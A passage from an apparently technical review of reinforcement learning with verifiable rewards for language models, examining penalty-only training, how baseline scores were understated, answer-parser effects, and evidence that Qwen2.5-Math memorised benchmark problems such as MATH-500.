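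The softmax argument is weaker support because it describes the choice of a single token, and a solution contains hundreds. Suppose a solution depends on five choices, and the model picks the right token one time in ten at each. It will write the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts. If penalties on the alternatives raise each chance to one half, it will write it once in 32 attempts. The solution would then be new for practical purposes, even though training only moved probability among tokens the model could already produce. Showing that training redistributes probability among tokens therefore doesn't settle the wider dispute over whether RLVR extends what a model can solve.

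Tang and colleagues tried to measure novelty directly by counting the short word sequences in each rollout that had never appeared before. Negative-only training produced the most and positive-only training the fewest. But the count doesn't distinguish new reasoning from nonsense, and one of their negative-only runs ended in nonsense.

Penalties can also damage knowledge outside the training subject. After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, Jin and colleagues tested it on LiveCodeBench and an instruction-following benchmark. Average pass@64 across the two fell from 55.3% to 44.3% with negative-only training, but only to 52.5% with positive-only training. On LiveCodeBench alone, single-attempt accuracy was 3.6% both before and after negative-only training, while it rose to 10.9% with positive-only training and 12.4% with GRPO. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which lowers a high-entropy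 model's scores because one bad token can ruin a program. Even so, a model that had only refined its prior knowledge shouldn't lose this much.

### Results on other models

Tang and colleagues trained three models on the DAPO problems for 300 steps, using right rollouts, wrong rollouts or both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind alone helped, but less than training on both. Training on wrong rollouts alone also matched DAPO on pass@32, which partly confirms the earlier result.

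Neither half worked on the other two models. Positive-only training taught Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, to guess answers without reasoning. Its reward dropped sharply and then recovered as the guesses improved, but accuracy fell on most of the AIME problems used for validation. With negative-only training, its output drifted into garbled text. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training with either half alone made it substantially worse.

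The training settings may explain some of this. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates, while Zhu and colleagues used four. The two halves give the same update on average only while the rollouts come from the current model, so with more updates per batch, each half can more easily go wrong in a different way. Still, the same settings worked when both halves were present.

All these models come from the Qwen family. Jin and colleagues ran the same comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four updates per batch for both models. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

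| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@64 | Llama accuracy | Llama pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 68.4 | 14.6 | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.4 | 57.4 |
| Positive-only | 42.3 | 67.7 | 21.0 | 58.8 |
| Negative-only | 42.7 | 73.5 | 17.1 | 57.0 |

On Qwen, negative-only training recovered 91% of GRPO's accuracy gain and positive-only training recovered 89%. On Llama, negative-only training recovered 37% and positive-only training 94%. Llama's entropy rose to 2.18 nats under negative-only training, more than twice Qwen's final level. Positive-only training didn't reduce Llama's pass@64, which was slightly higher than under negative-only training, but that difference comes entirely from three AIME 2025 problems.

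This may be due to GRPO rather than Llama's pretraining, because GRPO gives failures little weight on hard problems. If 1 rollout in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The fifteen penalties add up to as much as the one reward, but they fall on nearly everything the model writes, so their effects mostly cancel. By the same reasoning as before, their expected push is only a fifteenth of the reward's. A model that seldom succeeds therefore learns little from GRPO's penalties, whatever its family. Training Llama with the fixed rewards of +1 and −1 would separate the two explanations.

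### Long runs with penalties alone

Even on the models where it works, negative-only training eventually fails. Zhu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline after hundreds of updates, while the weighted version, which adds a small reward for successes, remained stable. They had argued that negative-only training limits itself because the updates stop once the model stops making mistakes, but the model keeps making mistakes on problems it can't solve. As it masters the easier problems, a growing share of the penalties comes from groups in which every rollout is wrong, and these contain no information about where a right answer lies. This could explain both the decline and the garbled text, though none of these experiments tested it by leaving such groups out.

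Penalties can also fall on good reasoning, because a wrong solution often shares a long opening with a right one and training penalizes the whole rollout. Gu and colleagues measured how much each update raised the probability of right rollouts. The increase was larger when they moderately weakened the penalties on hard problems, but it disappeared when they weakened them too far.

Tang and colleagues describe a more technical cause of instability. Reinforcement learning systems usually use separate programs to generate rollouts and compute updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Training on wrong rollouts widened this gap, and heavier penalties widened it further. A large gap can make training collapse because the updates are computed from probabilities that the generating program didn't use.

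Zhu and colleagues suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues tried something similar on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used only penalties for the first half of training, then gradually increased the weight on successes in the second half. Average accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO from the start, and pass@64 was 72.0%, compared with 71.3%.

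## Was the score before training measured fairly?

A gain is the final score minus the starting score, and published starting scores for the same model can differ by 20 points or more. Agarwal and colleagues reported a starting score of 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues reported 49.4%, and Gao and colleagues reported 53.0%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which tested many published models with one common evaluation. Starting scores for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B range from 5% in Lv and colleagues' experiment to 64.6% in the common evaluation.

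If the final score is right, every point missing from the starting score becomes a point of apparent gain.

### How a starting score comes out too low

The chat template can lower a model's score before training. This is the fixed text that software wraps around a question to mark whose turn it is, often with a standing instruction called the system prompt. An unfamiliar template can make a base model ramble or loop. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested six base models with DeepSeek-R1's template, with Qwen-Math's template and with none. The Llama and DeepSeek models became better at answering questions with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Using the same template for every model therefore favors some models over others. *Reasoning or Memorization?*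 also found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports large template effects even in a model as big as Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

A strict answer parser misses correct answers that the model writes in the wrong place. A short token limit cuts solutions off, so a correct solution of 3,500 tokens scores zero under a limit of 3,000. Zero-shot prompting gives a base model a question but no worked examples to show what kind of response is expected.

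Training tends to fix all of these faults, because the model usually trains with the same template, token limit and parser that the researchers use in the final test. The poor set-up therefore lowers the final score much less than it lowered the starting score.

### Seven papers and their baselines

In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with Qwen's official scores or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements. They concluded that most of the papers had understated the starting model's score, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one. If so, better prompts, parsers and sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without training.

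*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondary summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the seven papers. Five of them include MATH-500 scores for a model that Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured, so the essay's comparison is easy to repeat. The scores below come from the papers' own tables, which may have changed since the essay appeared.

| Method and model | Reported start | Independent start | After training | Reported gain | Gain from independent start |
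|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, negative entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, correctness on one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
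| Prabhudesai and colleagues, negative entropy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The first two gains shrink by more than two thirds. One-example training still shows a large gain, though the independent score for its starting model had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three runs. The last two gains barely change. None of the five gains disappears, but Shao and colleagues' format run ended at 63.2%, below the independent starting score.

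According to the summary, the complaint against Zhao and colleagues concerns zero-shot testing and a poor output format, with official few-shot scores as the standard. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with an untrained model's few-shot score isn't entirely fair. They reply that training should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training. This is reasonable, but the few-shot score depends on the examples used. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one well-chosen example helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than four standard ones.

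The remaining two papers are Verifree, which presents a method that trains on the probability of a reference answer, and Shafayat and colleagues' study of self-training. According to the summary, Verifree always took the most likely token, which Qwen3's documentation advises against, and Shafayat and colleagues started from scores well below those seen in practice. The summary gives no numbers for either complaint.

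### Would the trained model also score higher?

The independent starting scores in the table come from one evaluation set-up and the final scores from another. If a better set-up added 15 points to every model, trained or not, the original gains would be unchanged.

The common evaluation seems to raise the untrained model's score by about 15 points and trained models' scores by little or nothing. In that evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training, and three published models trained from it with correctness rewards scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues' correctness run ended within that range, at 78.5%, but started at about 49%. Correctness training therefore gained 12 to 15 points in the common evaluation, about half of the 29.1 that Shao and colleagues report. Zhu and colleagues, who measured the same model at 63.2% before training, found a gain of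 13 points with GRPO on MATH.

The comparison is still indirect because the three published models were trained with different recipes from Shao and colleagues' runs. Alibaba's own technical report also gives the base model 55.4% rather than 64.3%, though that score was measured with four examples and on the full MATH test set, not the 500-problem selection.

Some published gains disappeared in the common evaluation. The Open-RS models were trained by reinforcement learning from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. On AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for their starting model. Of the models trained from that starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

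Even a standard evaluation can understate a model's ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH-500 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. When Lyu sampled from this base model, nearly all of its responses ran to the token limit, so the 3.3% mostly reflects the model's failure to stop.

### A prompt of filler text

Shao and colleagues tested how much their starting score depended on the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the MATH-500 problems under five prompts, including the "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. The last column below is the score divided by the share of readable answers, assuming that unreadable answers score nothing.

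| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers | Accuracy when readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, which asks for a boxed answer | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The filler text raised the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points over the default prompt, but it raised the score by 19.4 points. Even if all the extra readable answers were right, at least 14 points of the gain must come from better answers. The "Math Problem:" label also scored higher than the default, even though it produced fewer readable answers. Qwen's default prompt seems to make this model perform worse, and nobody has explained why meaningless Latin would improve its answers.

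Hidden settings also make the scores harder to compare. Hochlehnert and colleagues specified no system prompt, but the software for Qwen2.5-Math silently inserts a default when the user leaves it out. Using Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt, Shao and colleagues measured 61.6%, fairly close to the 64.3% in the common evaluation.

Treating 68.8% as the model's true starting score would be wrong. Shao and colleagues say that randomly picked prompts don't always help, and picking the prompt with the best test score uses the test's answer key. A fair search would choose the prompt on separate problems, and the same search would be run for the trained model.

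Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt and tested it with the same one. Runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, although they had started up to 13.8 points apart. They suggest that the behavior a good prompt brings out is a subset of what RLVR easily brings out. If so, changing the prompt would have produced a large part of the default-prompt gain without training.

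### Answers that moved into the box

A parser can produce a gain even when the model's answers haven't changed. Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* measures this by scoring the same stored outputs twice. The first reading uses an answer extractor from public evaluation code. The second uses a fixed extractor that accepts any explicitly stated answer, whether in a box or after words such as "the answer is". If the first reading finds a gain of $g_{\text{rep}}$ from training and the second finds $g_{\text{fix}}$, then

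$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy rose by 30.6 points after reinforcement learning when only boxed answers were counted. When the same text was rescored with an extractor that also reads unboxed answers, the gain was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from answers that the model had stated outside a box before reinforcement learning.

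Lyu examined seven pairs of released models, each a base model and a version trained from it only by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Four pairs showed a clear gain outside mathematics that was measurable with the fixed extractor. Two of these started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. The tests were ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

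The base models could state an answer but seldom boxed it. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. Where neither model hit the token limit, the figures were 34.7% and 81.9%, so truncation doesn't explain the difference.

Lyu's main finding held up in several checks. Two language models each read 2,720 responses without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. By their readings, the format share was 77%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86% when it didn't. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered it to 75%.

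The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of extractor. On the ARC-Challenge outputs that gave a gain of 30.6 points, the gain was only 1.0 point with Qwen2.5-Math's own extractor, which also searches the text for letters. Another public extractor gave a loss of 1.8 points, because it searches for a line beginning "Answer:" that neither prompt had requested. Across all models, tests and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

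The 82% applies to a fairly narrow setting. Nearly all of it comes from extractors that look for a boxed answer first, and Lyu chose to apply them to these multiple-choice tests, so it is not an estimate for any published score. However, 13 of the 17 published results that Lyu surveyed also came from reading answers out of generated text. In an early trial with a different prompt, the share for one Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair on MMLU was only 31%. On Qwen2.5-32B, trained with DAPO, it was 2.1%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the claim to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. That limit seems right, although we can't separate the effect of size from that of the training recipe with only one larger pair.

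The 82% also does not apply to the mathematics benchmarks in the control experiments. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs contained a box both before and after training, and the format share was close to zero for extractors that read the box. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language-model judge found almost no right answers that the parser had missed. Low starting scores on MATH-500 therefore probably come more from prompts that produce bad or unfinished solutions than from good solutions the parser couldn't read.

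Other work from 2026 is less clear. Chang, Zhang and Wu, whom Lyu cites, trained their own models and scored them with a strict and a lenient scorer. They attribute most of the gain under the strict scorer to accuracy there catching up with accuracy under the lenient one. This result applies to the training domain, so the share of the gain that comes from format there must depend on the scorer and on how well the base model follows the format. Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel, also cited by Lyu, first adapted every model, including the base models, to the benchmark with test-time reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models' advantage then largely disappeared. This is weaker evidence of a measurement fault than it seems, because test-time reinforcement learning is itself training and can raise accuracy substantially.

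### Sampling error and seeds

Even a fair set-up gives an uncertain score. For one attempt at each of $n$ problems with average accuracy $\bar{p}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}$, which is about 2 points for 500 problems at 70% and about 7 points for 30 AIME problems at 20%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 and 10 points. Testing both models on the same problems reduces that error if the models tend to solve the same ones.

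The error has two sources. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

The first term comes from randomness in the model's answers, and averaging $K$ attempts per problem divides it by $K$. The second comes from which problems the examiners happened to choose, and extra attempts don't reduce it. A model that solves every AIME problem 20% of the time would have an error of 7.3 points with one attempt per problem and 1.8 with sixteen. A model that always solves six of the 30 problems and never solves the other 24 would score 20% every time, but a new set of 30 problems could easily give it 13% or 27%.

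Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent sampling on AIME's 30 problems can't produce a true standard deviation above about 9 points, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single AIME run is close to useless for comparing similar models. Hochlehnert's team recommends averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Repeated tests of one trained model still don't measure how much a second training run would differ, and that difference was large in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

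Sampling settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. By contrast, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* found similar scores at temperatures of 0.6 and 1. Baobao Algorithm Notes lists a temperature of 0.1 among the faults alleged against two of the seven papers. But Hochlehnert and colleagues tested temperature on models already trained for long reasoning, and base models may respond differently. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster also changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.

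### Which comparisons survive

A wrong starting score changes the size of every gain measured from it, but not the gap between two runs that start from the same score. The table repeats Shao and colleagues' final MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gives the recovered share calculated from each starting score.

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Recovered share | Gain from 64.3% | Recovered share |
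|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 78.5 | 29.1 | 100% | 14.2 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 93% | 12.2 | 86% |
| Wrong labels | 73.5 | 24.1 | 83% | 9.2 | 65% |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 74% | 6.5 | 46% |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | 47% | −1.1 | −8% |

The order of the rewards stays the same, and correctness still finishes 7.7 points above random. But with the higher starting score, correctness accounts for a larger share of the gain. The best answer-blind rewards fell about 7 points short of correctness, which is about a quarter of a 29-point gain but half of a 14-point gain. The objection therefore weakens the claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones, and correctness training still produces a substantial gain.

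The corrected shares are rough estimates. With the smaller denominator, a 2-point error in a control run's final score changes its share by 14 percentage points instead of 7. The format-trained model might also score above 63.2% under a better prompt, in which case the −8% would be too low. Re-testing the starting model and all the trained models under one well-chosen prompt would settle both questions. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release trained models and individual outputs so that others can run such tests.

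Comparisons between papers and between model families are less well controlled, because the prompts differ as well as the models. Gupta and Joshi attribute the unresolved dispute over spurious rewards to differences in prompts, clipping and models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, only the Qwen2.5-Math models had a system prompt, so part of the contrast between a large Qwen gain and a flat Llama result may come from how much each model's prompt had lowered its score before training, and therefore how much training could recover.

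## Are the models recalling the test problems?

MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math. If the model's pretraining data included some of these problems or their solutions, its scores partly measure memory. Such overlap, called *contamination*, could make almost any reward look useful.

Suppose a model has memorized a 200-token solution and continues it correctly with a probability of 99.8% at each token. It will reproduce the whole solution 67% of the time. If training raises the probability to 99.95%, it will do so 90% of the time. Any reward that makes the model stick more closely to what it already tends to write can have this effect, even if the reward doesn't depend on right answers. The training problems don't need to overlap with the test problems, because the model memorized the solution before this training began. Better formatting would also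 raise scores, since a remembered answer counts only if the grading program can read it.

### Finishing the question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination by giving models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and having them continue it, always picking the most likely token. The researchers checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether it contained the right answer.

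One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From this opening, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

The table shows how often each model reconstructed the rest of a problem from its first 60%, and how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly when given 60% of the problem and when given all of it. LiveMathBench contains 100 problems from 2025.

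| Benchmark | Reconstructed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reconstructed by Llama3.1-8B | Qwen right from 60% | Qwen right from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Exact matches on more than half of MATH-500 are hard to explain unless the model had seen the problems. Some endings are easy to guess, and even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text. But guessing can't account for the 50-point difference between the models on MATH-500 when they were given 60%. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems from the full text and still solved four from only 40% of it.

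The model could remember a question without remembering its answer, though, and solve the problem normally once it has restored the full text. The researchers suspect that its training data included solutions too, because its continuations include coherent reasoning and Python code. That is weaker evidence, since this model writes Python for most problems anyway.

### The reward comparison again

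The researchers also repeated Shao and colleagues' experiment. Random and wrong-label rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, but they barely changed Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. The score of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also barely changed.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* then compares these gains with the effect of removing the official chat template, which alone raised the untrained model's score from 50.6% to 72.2%. The trained models' scores mostly rose towards this level, and the paper interprets the rise as memory recall.

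The template result alone doesn't indicate recall. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reconstructs only 21.2% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, yet the template lowers its score even more, from 67.6% to 40.0%. If the template lowered scores mainly by blocking recall, the model that recalls less should have lost less.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To remove contamination, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, and called the resulting benchmark RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with $i$ steps, it takes an expression with $j$ steps and another with $i-1-j$, and joins them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The benchmark has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the 5-step problems is

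$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

A model will almost never match an answer like this to the last decimal, so a 0-or-1 reward would nearly always be 0. The researchers instead used a reward for closeness. If the model answers $a$ and the right answer is $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

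where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8,500 earns about 0.495. A model that ignores the complicated middle term and simply adds the two squares gets 8,586, which earns 0.9998. The score therefore measures how close the answers are, not how many are exactly right.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 training and 300 validation problems for each. With the correct reward, it improved steadily and passed *Max@16*, the best reward among 16 attempts by the model before training. Random and wrong-label rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. The inverted reward, which favors worse answers, made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern but did not pass Max@16 even with the correct reward.

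The researchers conclude that mathematical strength can't explain why random rewards help Qwen, because a strong model should have improved on new problems too. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in allowing little choice of method, because the model can only work through the expression piece by piece. If random rewards help by bringing out a better strategy, such as the code reasoning that Shao and colleagues propose, they would help little here. The result is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it fits both recall and a change of strategy.

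New problems written in words resemble MATH-500 more closely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not reconstruct any AIME 2025 problem from the first 60% of its text. The correctness reward had a clear advantage on that test in Shao and colleagues' runs, although the test has only 30 problems.

### Did the answers stay the same?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also uses ROUGE-L to compare what Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote before and after training. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and a score of 1 means the texts are identical.

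| Reward | MATH-500 | 5-step arithmetic | 10-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Wrong labels | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The researchers take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model retrieves stored answers there. They also found that the model gave consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, both before and after training with random rewards. Its probabilities on 10-step arithmetic were more spread out.

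Neither measurement separates memory from ordinary problem solving very well. Two attempts at a long calculation can differ in nearly every intermediate number, which lowers the overlap even if the method is the same. A model can also be confident about a number because it has just calculated it earlier in its answer. On MATH-500, the overlap after training on wrong labels was only 0.008 higher than after training on correct ones, so if high overlap shows recall, the model trained on correct labels relied on recall almost as much as the one trained on wrong labels.

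### Looking for recall inside the model

If the model had already memorized the answers, it is unclear why it often failed to give them before training. To find out why, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal workings of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those of a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, and both stayed high on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen had learned to go directly from the problem to a stored answer, and had become somewhat worse at handling language in general. But perplexity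 on the right answers could also have fallen because the model got better at solving the problems.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the gain. Copying the feed-forward activity restored more of the gain than copying the attention activity. The effect remained high through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. In other measurements, the model processed leaked problems most differently from other problems at layers 18 to 20. They conclude that these layers trigger retrieval of stored answers and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the signal.

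They tested this by putting the original feed-forward weights back into parts of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on the problems they classified as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was even more sensitive, and its accuracy on 38 leaked problems fell from 39.5% to 2.6%. These layers clearly contribute to the gain, but it is less clear that they do so by retrieving memorized answers.

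The main difficulty is that Yan and colleagues counted as leaked every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. This group would also include problems that the model now solves because it finishes its answers or writes code. The original model scores 78% on the MATH-500 group, which is supposed to contain only problems it got wrong, so some of the earlier failures probably came from the prompt or from chance.

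MinervaMath is an even odder choice of contaminated benchmark. In the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem and reconstructed the rest for only 0.4% of them, about as few as on the new benchmarks. The model may still have seen the problems in training without being able to recite them. But if restoring layers 18 to 20 lowers accuracy on a benchmark with so little sign of exposure, those layers may do something more general than recall.

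### Turning the effect up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control the effect directly by multiplying the activity of ten chosen neurons in a layer by a constant while the model wrote its answers. At layer 18, reducing their activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The same changes had no consistent effect on uncontaminated problems.

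These neurons were chosen partly because their output favored the tokens of the known right answer, so turning them up might raise accuracy by pushing the model towards that answer, even if the model had never memorized it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same method should then have helped on the clean problems too, and it didn't. That difference is some evidence for recall, though the effect of turning up the neurons is small compared with the 20 or so points that random rewards can add.

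A more selective version of the intervention weakens 50 neurons in layer 19, and only when a detector classes the problem as leaked. The detector did so for 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to solve. Under this intervention, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong and still solved the other 109, though a stronger intervention might have removed more right answers.

The detector never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems, so accuracy there didn't change. That is a good result for the detector, but it can't show that weakening the neurons leaves ordinary reasoning intact, because the method never weakened them on those problems. Yan and colleagues also report a small gain on LiveMathBench from spurious rewards, which they attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already had. If better formatting and existing abilities can produce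 gains on clean problems, they could also produce some of the gains on MATH-500.

### Gains on Llama and QwQ

Chen et al. argue that random rewards can help even where contamination is not the cause. They used coin-toss rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although it comes from the family that researchers most suspect of contamination. Two stronger models, the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, also improved on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not.

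Their explanation is that stronger models benefit more, where strength means how often the model is already right on the training problems. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are right. With a correctness reward, the right rollouts together receive $n(1-n/G)$ more than they would if each got the group's average reward. With a random reward, this advantage is zero on average, so the expected loss is

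$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Chen et al. take this as a reason stronger models are more likely to improve. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are right, and losing less than under a correctness reward doesn't mean the model gains. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't show what makes them better.

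The experiments are more persuasive than the formula, though neither model is a clean counterexample. Chen et al. describe Llama and QwQ as families with no reported contamination, but elsewhere say the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The partial-prompt test found little sign of contamination in the base Llama, but learning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions could have added some. Alibaba's Qwen team made QwQ and the later Qwen3-14B-Base, which reconstructed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each. Past AIME problems are also public.

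Chen et al. also point out that none of the sources of their DeepScaleR training problems appears in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes it less likely that the model had memorized those problems, but it doesn't address whether the model had memorized the test problems.

The distilled Llama may have improved because random rewards happened to shorten its responses. The model writes long solutions, and the run with clipping limited them to 8,192 tokens, so some of its early failures may have been unfinished answers. Finishing more answers within the limit would raise the score without recall or better reasoning.

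### What would separate recall from a new strategy

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many MATH-500 problems, but much weaker evidence that this exposure caused the gains from control rewards. Both sides may be partly right, since recall could add to the gains on Qwen2.5-Math even if other models improve without it. Most studies can't settle this because they rely on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

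A fairly direct test would change the numbers in MATH-500 problems so that the answers change but the wording barely does. Researchers could then test Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both versions before and after training with a random reward. If the gain comes from recall, it should mostly disappear on the altered problems, and the trained model should give the old answers to them more often. If the gain comes from a change of strategy, such as writing code or finishing answers, it should be about as large on the altered problems.

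A second check would be to split the original problems by whether the model could reconstruct them before reward training. If the gain comes from recall, it should be much larger on the problems the model could reconstruct. The two groups would need similar difficulty and starting accuracy, because well-known problems may also be easier.

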